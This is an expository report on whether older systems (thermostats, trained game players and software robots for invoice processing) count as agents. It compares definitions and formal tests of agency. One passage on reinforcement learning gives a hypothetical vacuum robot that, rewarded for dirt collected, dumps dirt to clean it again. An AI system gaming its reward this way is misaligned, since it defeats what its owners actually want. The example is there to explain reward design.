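# Were older algorithmic systems already agents? Recommenders, trading programs, software robots, control software and computer worms

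## What makes a program an agent

In computer science, an agent is a system that acts on its surroundings to achieve a goal. Artificial intelligence researchers were already arguing over what the word meant in the mid-1990s, when they applied it to mobile robots, programs that filtered email and characters in text-based online games. Companies now use it mostly for products built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. Well before those products existed, software traded shares, flew aircraft, recommended what to watch and copied itself between computers without a person approving each step. Whether any of that software was an agent depends on what the definition requires beyond acting to achieve a goal.

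A thermostat switches on a boiler when a room gets cold. A payroll program calculates a month's wages and sends the money to several hundred bank accounts. A trading program reads prices and places orders. All three act, yet few people would call all three agents, and it is hard to say which to exclude. The payroll program does far more arithmetic than the thermostat and matters more to more people. But the thermostat, unlike the payroll program, keeps checking the temperature that its own switching has produced.

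Specialists disagree even about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides by Russell, Norvig and Roli, lists it as one, alongside humans and robots. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that it is not, because it only compares the temperature with a setting and never evaluates what the difference means. The term has been in use for thirty years, but *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compiles ways of measuring agents, concludes that it still has no widely accepted definition.

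### Anything that senses and acts

The broadest definition in common use comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. The textbook defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors (called actuators in later editions). Sensors include a person's eyes and a robot's cameras, and effectors include hands and motors. For software, the chapter *Intelligent Agents* lists keystrokes, file contents and network packets as inputs, and displaying text, writing files and sending packets as actions.

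On this view, a table could in principle list the action such a system takes for every possible history of percepts, meaning everything its sensors have reported so far. Russell and Norvig call this mapping the agent function, and Russell and colleagues write it as *f* : *P*\* → *A*, where *P*\* is the set of possible percept histories and *A* is the set of available actions. The standard example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It detects which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square.

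But a program that converts miles to kilometres has a table like that too. Franklin and Graesser (1996) argued in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that every program meets the definition if the environment is whatever supplies its input and takes its output, and if input counts as sensing and output as acting.

Russell and Norvig more or less grant this. They write that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display 4 after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that doing so would hardly help anyone to understand the calculator. They mean the notion as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. That is reasonable for a textbook, which needs one framework wide enough for every machine it discusses, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular program is an agent, since the answer is always yes. *Governing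 AI Agents* (2025), a legal study, quotes another passage in which Russell and Norvig say that all programs do something, but that people expect computer agents to operate autonomously, persist, adapt to change and pursue goals. Much of the later argument is about which of these extra criteria to require.

### Feedback and persistence

Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten definitions of an agent then in use. The broadest, from Russell and Norvig, could include every program, while the narrowest required purposeful action in the real world and so excluded all software. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that theirs had too.

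Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time. It acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", and its actions affect what it will sense later. In practice, two conditions are enough to classify most programs. The system's output must affect its later input, and the system must keep running. A payroll program normally fails both. So does a spell checker that a writer runs over a finished document, but one that corrects words as the writer types might well pass. Both spell checkers do the same task, so the task can't be what makes a program an agent.

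A thermostat is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. They anticipated this and accepted it, placing the thermostat at the bottom of the range, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure". Their definition doesn't require a system to be clever or to learn. It doesn't require flexibility either, which they define as having actions that are not scripted and use to pick out narrower classes of agent, so a program that follows a script exactly can still be an agent.

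The phrase about an agent's own agenda excludes less than it seems to. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, traced the agenda to drives that are either built in or evolved. A thermostat has one drive, to hold the temperature within a range, and it is built into the wiring. If a purpose built in by an engineer counts as the system's own, then nearly any artefact with a function has an agenda. Franklin also tries to exclude mere tools by separating the instrument from the one who acts. A hammer changes the world, but the carpenter acts and the hammer is an instrument. He puts the payroll program with the hammer. The distinction is intuitive, but it is hard to see what supports it apart from the two conditions already given.

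Those conditions also have borderline cases. One is a backup program that runs every night, skips the files it copied the night before, copies the rest and stops. It senses a trace of its own earlier action, so there is some feedback, but it is off for most of the day. Franklin and Graesser expected such cases and wrote that their definition "must fail around the edges". In their account, whether something is an agent also depends on its setting, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is an agent in a lit room but not in a dark one.

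### Four characteristics

A yes-or-no definition of agency puts a thermostat and a human being in the same class. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, wanted to anticipate the harms of new systems and needed a way to distinguish between agents. They named four characteristics that tend to increase agency, rather than defining it as a property that a system either has or lacks.

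- *Underspecification* is the degree to which people can give the system a goal without telling it how to reach the goal. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, found its baffling move 37 without a programmer having written it in.
- *Directness of impact* is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world without a person in between. A program that adjusts a data centre's cooling has more of it than one that emails suggestions to an engineer.
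- *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which the system behaves as if someone had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective. A recommender that steadily pushes up the minutes people spend watching shows it clearly.
- *Long-term planning* is the degree to which the system's decisions depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, makes agreements now for the sake of positions it will need several turns later.

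Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher types the queries, follows the links, reads the papers and writes the review. A more agentic system would need only the topic and would do the rest. WebGPT, an early language model that could browse the web, did this to some extent. The goal is the same in both cases, but the person has to specify fewer of the steps when using the more agentic system.

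Chan and colleagues set no threshold for agency. They ascribe more of it to a system the more of the four characteristics it has, particularly in combination, so the list is better for comparing two systems than for deciding whether either one is an agent. Some of their definitions are also broader than they look. A system counts as goal-directed if it behaves "as if" it had an objective, whatever goes on inside it. Long-term planning includes making predictions over a long time horizon as well as making linked decisions, so a climate model would count as somewhat agentic although it decides nothing. Only the linked decisions are relevant to judging whether a program acts.

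They draw partly on economics, where principal-agent theory studies what happens when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who has different information and incentives. This brings back an everyday sense of "agent" that Franklin and Graesser had set aside: someone who acts on another's behalf. It also explains why underspecification comes first on the list, since a principal who spells out every movement is hardly delegating.

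### Autonomy and responsibility

People often use "autonomous" and "agentic" interchangeably. Chan and colleagues distinguish them, using "autonomous" in the engineer's sense of able to run for a long time without a human operator. Autonomy in this sense corresponds most closely to directness of impact and only partly to the other three characteristics. Many factory robots run this way, and Chan and colleagues say that these robots are autonomous but do not have agency.

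The example is good, but their reason for it is odd. They point out that the robots stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making, but none of the four characteristics measures that. Underspecification explains the case better, because an engineer has set the path of a typical welding arm in advance and the robot has almost nothing left to work out. It would also be more consistent to say that factory robots have very little agency, rather than none, since the scheme otherwise avoids flat statements.

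Russell and Norvig use "autonomy" in a different sense. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than its own perceptions. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to the mouth of its burrow and goes in to check that all is well. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches while the wasp is inside, the wasp comes out, drags it back and checks again, and it will do this dozens of times without changing the plan. No one supervises the wasp, so an engineer would call it autonomous. By Russell and Norvig's standard it has very little autonomy, because evolution supplied the plan and the wasp cannot learn that the plan is failing. The same applies to the welding arm. Calling an older system "autonomous" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies which sense they mean.

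Separating agency from moral responsibility also addresses the worry that calling software an agent excuses the people who built it. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the designers, companies and often badly paid workers behind a system. Chan and colleagues agree with these critics about the hidden people but reject the conclusion that AI agency is a myth. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They argue that people who believe software cannot have agency will not notice when humans are handing their own agency over to it.

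Chan and colleagues use employment to show how agency and responsibility can be separated. A court can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, but this does not mean that the employee did not act. Similarly, a program can be an agent while humans remain responsible for the harm it causes. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because an employee can also be held responsible and a program cannot, but if anything this leaves the humans with more responsibility. They also set aside consciousness and feeling, and none of the four characteristics depends on either.

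### Policies, scripts and learning

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions based on what it observes. The vacuum cleaner's policy is "If the square is dirty, suck; otherwise move." In a *scripted system*, such as the vacuum cleaner, a person wrote every response in advance. A *learned system* acquired its policy through training, either on data or by trial and error.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error. The designer chooses a numerical reward, the system tries out actions, and training makes those that lead to more reward more likely. Nobody tells the system how to earn the reward, so the choice of reward matters a great deal. Suppose the designer rewards Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner for the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift. Its best policy may then be to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it again. Giving it a point for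 every clean square at each moment works better, because the owner wants a clean floor.

A *language-model agent* is a large language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, in a loop, toward a stated goal. The model is a learned system that continues text. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes tools as the software that lets an agent execute actions and change its environment, for instance by editing a file or sending a message. A person states the goal in ordinary language, and the model writes a step. The surrounding software executes the step and adds the result to the text that the model reads, and the cycle repeats. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly describes systems that perceive and act with some autonomy and use tools as needed to achieve specific goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey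 of deployed products, includes only systems that can make substantial changes to their environment, which excludes systems that only converse.

Some computer scientists would now reserve the word "agent" for systems much like these. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses the working definition "A process has a program; an agent has a policy generator," and calls the restriction deliberate. Under this definition, an agent would have to produce policies as it runs, not just follow one. That may be a sensible convention for people who build new systems, but anyone who adopts it has decided most of the older cases before looking at them.

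Three less restrictive tests leave those cases open, and this report applies all three to each of the seven kinds of system, starting with the thermostat. Franklin and Graesser's definition gives a yes or no answer, based mainly on feedback and persistence. The four characteristics give a profile of each system. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes the adaptation test, a test of whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

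## The thermostat and the formal tests of agency

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature by repeatedly measuring the temperature, comparing it with the setting, and switching the heater on or off. If the setting is 20°C, the thermostat might turn the heater on when the reading falls to 19.5°C and off when it rises to 20.5°C. The gap between these two points stops the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. Engineers call this negative feedback because the heater's warmth raises the sensor's reading, which causes the thermostat to turn the heater off.

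The thermostat is a scripted system because its maker fixed the whole rule in advance. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about whether the description leaves something out.

The thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition, but it scores high on only some of the four characteristics from Chan and colleagues. Directness of impact is about as high as it can be, because no person intervenes between the switch and the boiler. Goal-directedness is also high, because the device was built to hold a temperature and behaves accordingly. It does no long-term planning. Underspecification is high only from the owner's point of view. The owner sets a temperature without specifying how to reach it, but the maker has already built the method into the device.

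### Purpose from feedback

In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the argument about such machines to Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state and a goal.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) classifies behaviour, which it defines as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if negative feedback steers it, so that the object's remaining error relative to the goal controls its next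 movement.

Their example is a target-seeking torpedo. A thermostat plainly fits the same pattern, though they never mention one. They reject the view that every machine is purposeful. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose. A clock has a use, but its hands are not moving toward any particular final position, and a gun works just as well when fired at random. Any purpose in these cases belongs to the designer or the user, whereas the torpedo's purpose is "intrinsic" to how it runs.

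The essay is appealing partly because it uses feedback to explain failures as well as successes. If a light-following machine overshoots its target and overcorrects, its swings grow until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare this with patients with a damaged cerebellum, who can sit still but spill a glass of water as they lift it, because the hand swings more and more widely on the way to the mouth. The same analysis explains both cases without relying on what the machine or the patient is thinking.

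The weak point is the phrase "may be interpreted". Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that it leaves their definition of purpose vague, but defend the concept as useful. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that their definition of behaviour is far too broad. It counts a motionless object as behaving when others move around it, because the object is changing relative to its surroundings. This objection is correct but has limited force, because the next step requires the object to supply its own energy, which excludes the motionless object.

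The energy requirement also causes a problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues class an object as passive if it merely controls energy that stays outside it, as a soaring bird does with the wind. A thermostat on a wall controls a boiler in the cellar. On a strict reading, the thermostat is therefore passive, and it can be purposeful only when counted together with the boiler.

In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) argue from the example of a car that follows a man down a road in order to run him over. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether the car is driven by a human being or by sensors and mechanical controls. The difference may matter very little for predicting where the car will go next, but it seems to be all that matters for deciding whether the car itself is trying to kill the man.

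### Three beliefs

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", extended the discussion from purpose to belief. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine.

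His reasons for doing this are practical. An engineer may have a program's complete listing but be unable to observe its state at a given moment. Simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow. It is often quicker to diagnose a fault as a false belief ("it thinks the file is still open") and then look in the code for where that belief is stored.

These reasons are weak for a thermostat, because a person can see its entire state at a glance. McCarthy knew this and used the thermostat as a simple practice case. He wrote that ascribing mental qualities is most straightforward for machines of known structure, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure is poorly known.

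The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage from one of his books in which he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room was too hot, too cold, or fine. Searle offered this as his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of the computer.

McCarthy's answer is less silly than Searle made it sound, since each "belief" picks out a state of the device that goes with a condition of the room. But it hardly meets McCarthy's own standard, under which ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If we are told that a person believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may put on a jumper, complain to the landlord or shut the window, whereas from the same statement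 about a thermostat we learn only the position of a switch. McCarthy said in advance that he would not answer objections of the form "unless it also does X", and he took mental qualities one at a time to avoid them, but this objection relies only on his own definition.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several strategies for predicting what a thing will do, and asked which is most useful for a given thing. An observer who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to the thing's parts, such as a thermostat's metal strip, which bends as it warms. An observer who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing will do what its maker built it to do. An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats it "as if it were a rational agent" whose beliefs and desires govern its actions, and predicts what such an agent would do. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach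 the ground doesn't help, because the want doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws do. But assuming that a chess program wants to win is more useful for predicting its moves than any amount of detail about its circuitry. Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance.

This is more careful than saying that thermostats have beliefs, but it leaves open how useful a description has to be, and to whom. An engineer with a wiring diagram will find different descriptions useful than a child who feels cold.

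### Device or agent: a calculation

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) replaced the human observer with a calculation. They record a system's inputs and outputs and compare two ways of explaining the record. A *device* description maps inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* description specifies a goal and treats the system as mostly choosing the action that best serves it.

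The calculation runs as follows.

1. List the possible devices, give each a starting weight, and work out how probable the recorded outputs would be under each one. The weighted average is *M*<sub>d</sub>, the probability of the record if the system is a device.
2. List the possible goals. For each goal, work out the best action at every point, and then the probability that a system pursuing that goal, with some rate of mistakes, would have acted as this one did. The weighted average is *M*<sub>g</sub>.
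3. Start from even odds between device and agent, and apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The even odds cancel, which leaves

P(agent | record) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description assumes that the triangle reacts only to its last move and to whatever is in the square ahead. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 10<sup>14</sup> fixed rules. A device description gains credit when the same situation keeps producing the same move. An agent description assumes that the triangle is trying to reach a particular balloon, so there are only four possible goals. It gains credit whenever a move is among the best for reaching that balloon.

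The table gives each result as a negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly a description predicts the moves, so the lower number wins.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
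| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

For the magenta balloon the difference is 6.85, so the odds in favour of an agent are *e*<sup>6.85</sup>, or about 940 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.999. The random walk has a 0.92 probability of being a device, though neither description predicts it well. The result for the detour to the blue balloon is sensible, since a system can pursue a goal clumsily.

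In another trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. It scores 64.49 as a device and 92.14 as an agent with a single fixed goal, so the device description fits much better. But if the list of possible agents includes ones that occasionally switch goals, the agent score drops to 30.30 and the verdict reverses. The triangle's moves are the same in both comparisons, so the verdict depends on the observer's idea of what an agent might do. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the probability subjective and saying that it includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

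They did not calculate a result for a thermostat, but they explain why Dennett's example is a borderline case. The rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. If both predict the same switching and start out equally probable, the probability that the thermostat is an agent stays at one half, however long anyone watches it.

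A system can also score highly without any deliberation. Part of the Go program AlphaGo is a policy network, a trained function that takes a board position and returns a move. It plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Describing it as an agent takes one short sentence saying that it wants to win at Go, whereas describing it as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. On this approach, a complicated reactive system with a simple goal is a far better candidate for agency than a thermostat.

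### Would it change its policy?

Kenton and colleagues hold that an agent acts as it does because of what the action will bring about, so it would act differently if the action brought about something else. A record of behaviour isn't enough by itself to establish this. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider.

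In their worked example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q* = 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

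If the mouse chooses right, it can find the cheese in two ways. It can go right and find the cheese there, with probability 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, or slip left when the cheese is on the left, with probability 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025. Choosing right therefore gives it a 0.70 chance of finding the cheese. Choosing left gives it a chance of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, so a mouse that wants cheese should choose right.

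The test is to change these numbers, let the mouse learn of the change (for instance over many trials), and see whether its rule for choosing changes too.

| Chance of going the chosen way (*p*) | Chance that the cheese is on the right (*q*) | Value of choosing right | Value of choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
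| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

If the cheese moves to the left, left becomes the better choice. Left also becomes better if the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, because the mouse should then aim away from the cheese. If both things happen at once, right is better again. In general, right is better than left by (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1), so the choice makes no difference when either probability is one half. A mouse that followed these reversals would be choosing for the sake of the cheese. One that always went right would look just as clever in the first row but would fail in the second.

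Kenton and colleagues add two checks. In the first, the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up. If the mouse still changed its rule whenever the cheese moved, it would be reacting to the cheese for some reason other than to get it. In the second, the mouse still controls its position, but its position no longer affects whether it finds cheese. A cheese-seeking mouse should then ignore the ice, which would show that position is a means and cheese is the end. Using the results of all such experiments, an algorithm can work out which parts of a system are decisions and which are goals, without anyone labelling them beforehand.

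Their proof that the algorithm gets the right answer assumes that the agent always chooses the best available policy and that the experimenter can make any part of the world respond to any other part in any way. Real mice and laboratories don't meet these assumptions, so in practice the test is a way of thinking about a system, or something to run in a simulation.

### The heater that cools

Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit but leaves the thermostat unchanged. The owner wants 20°C and the room is at 17°C, so the thermostat switches the unit on. The room falls to 16°C, which is still below the setting, so the unit stays on and the room keeps getting colder. The feedback now increases the error it used to correct.

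The thermostat has responded to the temperature throughout, so its behaviour is sensitive to its surroundings in a loose sense, but its policy has not changed. It still follows the rule "below the setting, switch on", which was good for a heater but is terrible for a cooler, because nothing in the thermostat revises the rule. The thermostat is therefore not an agent by the adaptation test.

But if the thermostat's designers had known that the unit would cool, they would have connected the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. They treat reinforcement learning in the same way. Once engineers freeze the policy after training, it keeps choosing the same actions in the same situations even if those actions start to have different effects, so it generally fails the test. The training process passes, because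 training in the altered world would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues regard this less as an inconvenience than as a discovery that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

That seems right about reinforcement learning, but less informative about thermostats, because the process that creates a thermostat includes engineers, who are already agents. A hammer would pass for the same reason, since a toolmaker who learned that nails had become softer would make a lighter one, and so would the payroll program. With reinforcement learning, software does the adapting. Someone has to restart the training run, but nobody has to work out the new rule, and a recommender that keeps retraining on fresh data doesn't need restarting. For a scripted system, then, it is more useful to ask who or what would rewrite the script.

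A controller could also pass this particular experiment without help from its makers if it checked whether its unit was warming or cooling the room and reversed its own rule when the temperature moved the wrong way. It would need only a few more lines of code than an ordinary digital thermostat, so passing the test in one respect doesn't take much intelligence.

Kenton and colleagues make two complaints about the calculation by Orseau and colleagues. One is that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between left and right, every description of it is already about as short as it can be, so adding a goal can't shorten it. The thermostat is an example. The calculation doesn't settle whether it is an agent, which is a smaller fault than giving the wrong answer.

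The other objection is that the calculation considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake a lucky accident for an agent. The example given is the rock in the pipe. I don't think it is the most serious one, because "stay put" is such a short description of the rock as a device that a description in terms of a goal could not easily do better.

A trained network such as AlphaGo's shows more clearly how the two approaches differ. Orseau and colleagues' calculation gives it a high score as an agent, because the goal of winning is such a short explanation of its moves. Once its training has stopped, it fails the adaptation test, because it would go on playing the same moves if someone changed the rules so that the loser won. The calculation shows that a goal predicts the network's moves well under the rules it was trained on, and the adaptation test shows that the prediction would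 fail if those rules changed. The calculation needs only a recording of what the system does, while the adaptation test needs an experiment or a good knowledge of how the system works.

### Agency relative to an observer

Both tests depend on choices made before applying them. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a variable counts as a decision or a goal depends on which other variables are in the model. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency in general depends on such choices. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that an observer can't settle whether a system meets any of these conditions without prior commitments, which together they call a reference frame.

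A thermostat's boundary may enclose the switch, the switch and the boiler, or the whole history of its design, and moving the boundary has already changed the verdict twice. The thermostat adapts if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°. An observer can still describe this as its goal, just as they can say that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Behaviour alone doesn't separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, so some further principle is needed. For example, anything a system does is consistent with the "goal" of valuing every outcome equally, because that goal gives no reason to prefer one action over another.

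The formal tests can rule out the broken thermostat as an agent. Its output never varies, so a device description of it is as short as such descriptions get, and it would do the same thing if the heater cooled. Abel and colleagues could reply that choosing one of these tests is itself choosing a frame, but that doesn't make the choice "arbitrary", as they call it. Someone deciding whether to keep using a thermostat after the heater is replaced has good reason to care about adaptation and to leave the designers out of the assessment. Abel and colleagues themselves mention usefulness, as Dennett uses it, as one possible principle for selecting frames. They also say that their argument is informal, and they leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of the claim to later work. Velocity in physics is also relative to a frame, but there is a rule for converting measurements from one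 frame to another, and nobody has yet given such a rule for agency.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion by examining how goal-directedness is measured. They mainly criticise a later measure, by MacDermott and colleagues, of how well a system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming that it is optimising a given goal. They first remove the cheese from the mouse example. Every move is then equally good, so a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns, and again its behaviour cannot reveal a preference. They conclude that such a measure reflects the fit between a formal model and a system, not a property of the system alone.

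The adaptation test handles these two cases better than a purely behavioural measure does, because the experimenter can put the cheese back, or make one direction safe, and see what the mouse does. But it doesn't resolve their point about granularity. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and if the model leaves out hunger, Kenton and colleagues' procedure will label the cheese as the goal. The thermostat has the same problem. Its owner would say that it controls the room's temperature, but a candle under the sensor will keep the heating off while the room freezes, so it might be more accurate to say that it controls the sensor's temperature.

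Looking inside a system may not reveal its goal either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The study covered only two kinds of classifier and some toy networks, and a different method might succeed, but it shows that a goal need not be written anywhere obvious. The thermostat is an unusually easy case because its setting is printed on a dial, though even then it is unclear whether the number refers to the temperature of the room or of the sensor.

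Rajcic and Søgaard would keep such measures, but they ask researchers to state the assumptions behind them and to use them only where those assumptions hold. McCarthy had suggested something similar in 1979, when he defined a deliberate action as one that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. He thought that such a "what if" question has a definite answer only within an approximate theory, which determines what changes and what stays fixed. In his example, two ski instructors argue over whether a pupil fell because he kept his knees straight or because he failed to put his weight on the downhill ski. After watching a film of the fall, they agree that it was the knees. They can agree because they share a theory of skiing, and within that theory the answer may be quite rigorous, even though neither has tried to imagine a whole world in which the pupil skied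 differently.

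## Robotic process automation and its renaming as agentic automation

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that operates other programs through their screens, as an office worker would, by following a script that a person has written or recorded. The "robot" is a program that opens windows, clicks buttons and copies text, and companies use it mainly to move information between systems that have no other connection. Like a thermostat, a software robot follows rules that its maker fixed in advance, but its script can run to hundreds of steps and may end by making a payment. UiPath, one of the largest sellers of RPA, now describes its business as "agentic automation", so whether these robots are agents is now partly a question about marketing.

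### One invoice, step by step

Suppose a stationery supplier emails a company an invoice for £1,240. A typical script would handle it like this.

1. *Trigger.* An email with an attachment arrives in the accounts mailbox, which starts the robot.
2. *Login.* The robot opens the purchasing program, types a stored username and password, and clicks "Sign in".
3. *Reading.* It copies two fields from the invoice: the order number, 4471, and the total, £1,240.
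4. *Rule.* It looks up order 4471 in the purchasing program and compares the agreed price with the total. If they differ by no more than £5, it goes on to the next step.
5. *Entry.* It opens the accounting program, clicks "New bill", types the supplier, order number and total into the form, clicks "Save" and waits for a confirmation number.
6. *Exception.* If the prices differ by more than £5, the order number is missing or no confirmation appears, it puts the invoice in a clerk's queue with a note of which check failed.

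A developer planned every branch of the script, including the one that hands the invoice to a clerk. Nothing in the script represents what an invoice is or why a company avoids paying one twice. If the supplier sends the same invoice again, the robot will enter it again unless the developer added a check for duplicates.

An *attended* robot runs on an employee's computer, and the employee starts it. A call-centre worker might use one to copy a customer's new address into three programs while the customer is still on the phone. An *unattended* robot runs on a server with nobody watching, and is started by a schedule or by an event such as the email in the invoice example. The script may be the same in both cases.

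### Why a moved button stops a robot

The robot has to find the box for the total before it can type in it. When the developer builds the script, the RPA software stores a description of the box, such as its name in the page's code, its label or its position on the screen, and on each run the robot looks for a match. A clerk would hardly notice if the next version of the accounting program renamed "Total" as "Amount due" or changed the layout, but a robot that searches by name finds nothing after the renaming and stops. A robot that goes by position may do worse when the layout changes, since it will type £1,240 into whatever box is now in that spot.

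An employee using an attended robot sees a fault at once and can finish the job by hand. If an unattended robot fails overnight, it can leave several hundred invoices unprocessed or fill in several hundred wrong boxes.

*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, McIntyre and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with managers who had led RPA projects and describes two cases. In one, a hospital spent about 18 months on a robot for insurance paperwork. The robot could handle two narrow tasks for one insurer and one department, and it saved about a fifth of one employee's time. Quarterly updates to the hospital's records system and constant changes to insurers' websites broke the robot, and the hospital eventually had to build a direct data connection for it.

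The other case is a large company with an invoice robot much like the one above. The robot took a year to deploy and was only 60% accurate at first, rising to 95% after six months of corrections. Five people working with it could do what had previously taken twenty, but the company needed two full-time employees to monitor it, fix faults and add new invoice formats. Neither organisation extended RPA to other work. Wornow and colleagues picked these cases from a larger set of interviews, and they were proposing a replacement for RPA built on the language model GPT-4, so the cases are probably worse than average. Their replacement completed only 40% of 30 test tasks.

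### The payroll program and the factory robot

A payroll program normally fails both of Franklin and Graesser's conditions, feedback and persistence. A software robot comes closer to meeting the feedback condition, because clicking "New bill" opens a form, which the robot reads before its next action.

Suppose a company replaces its payroll program with a robot that does the same sums by typing each employee's hours into a spreadsheet and copying out the answers. The employees receive the same wages, but the robot's output now affects its input at every step, so it meets a condition that the payroll program failed. It is hard to believe that the company has created an agent by choosing a more roundabout way to calculate wages. The condition would be more convincing if it counted only feedback that changes what the program does next. The invoice robot has a little of that feedback, because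 a missing confirmation number sends it down a different branch, but most of its clicks follow a fixed sequence as long as the expected box is there.

Whether the robot persists depends on how the company runs it. An unattended robot that watches a mailbox all day meets this condition, but an attended robot that copies one address and closes does not. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, the same script can therefore be an agent on a server but not on an employee's computer. They would probably accept this, since they also held that a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

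Of the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues list, the invoice robot has only directness of impact to a large degree, and an attended robot has less of it because an employee is standing by. The robot's task has almost no underspecification, because the developer has specified every click. The steps depend on one another, but the developer planned them. The robot is also less goal-directed than it first appears. The company wants invoices processed and could count them, but the robot doesn't adjust its behaviour to raise the count. If a typing error in the script makes step 4 compare the total with the order number, the robot will send almost every invoice to the clerk, day after day.

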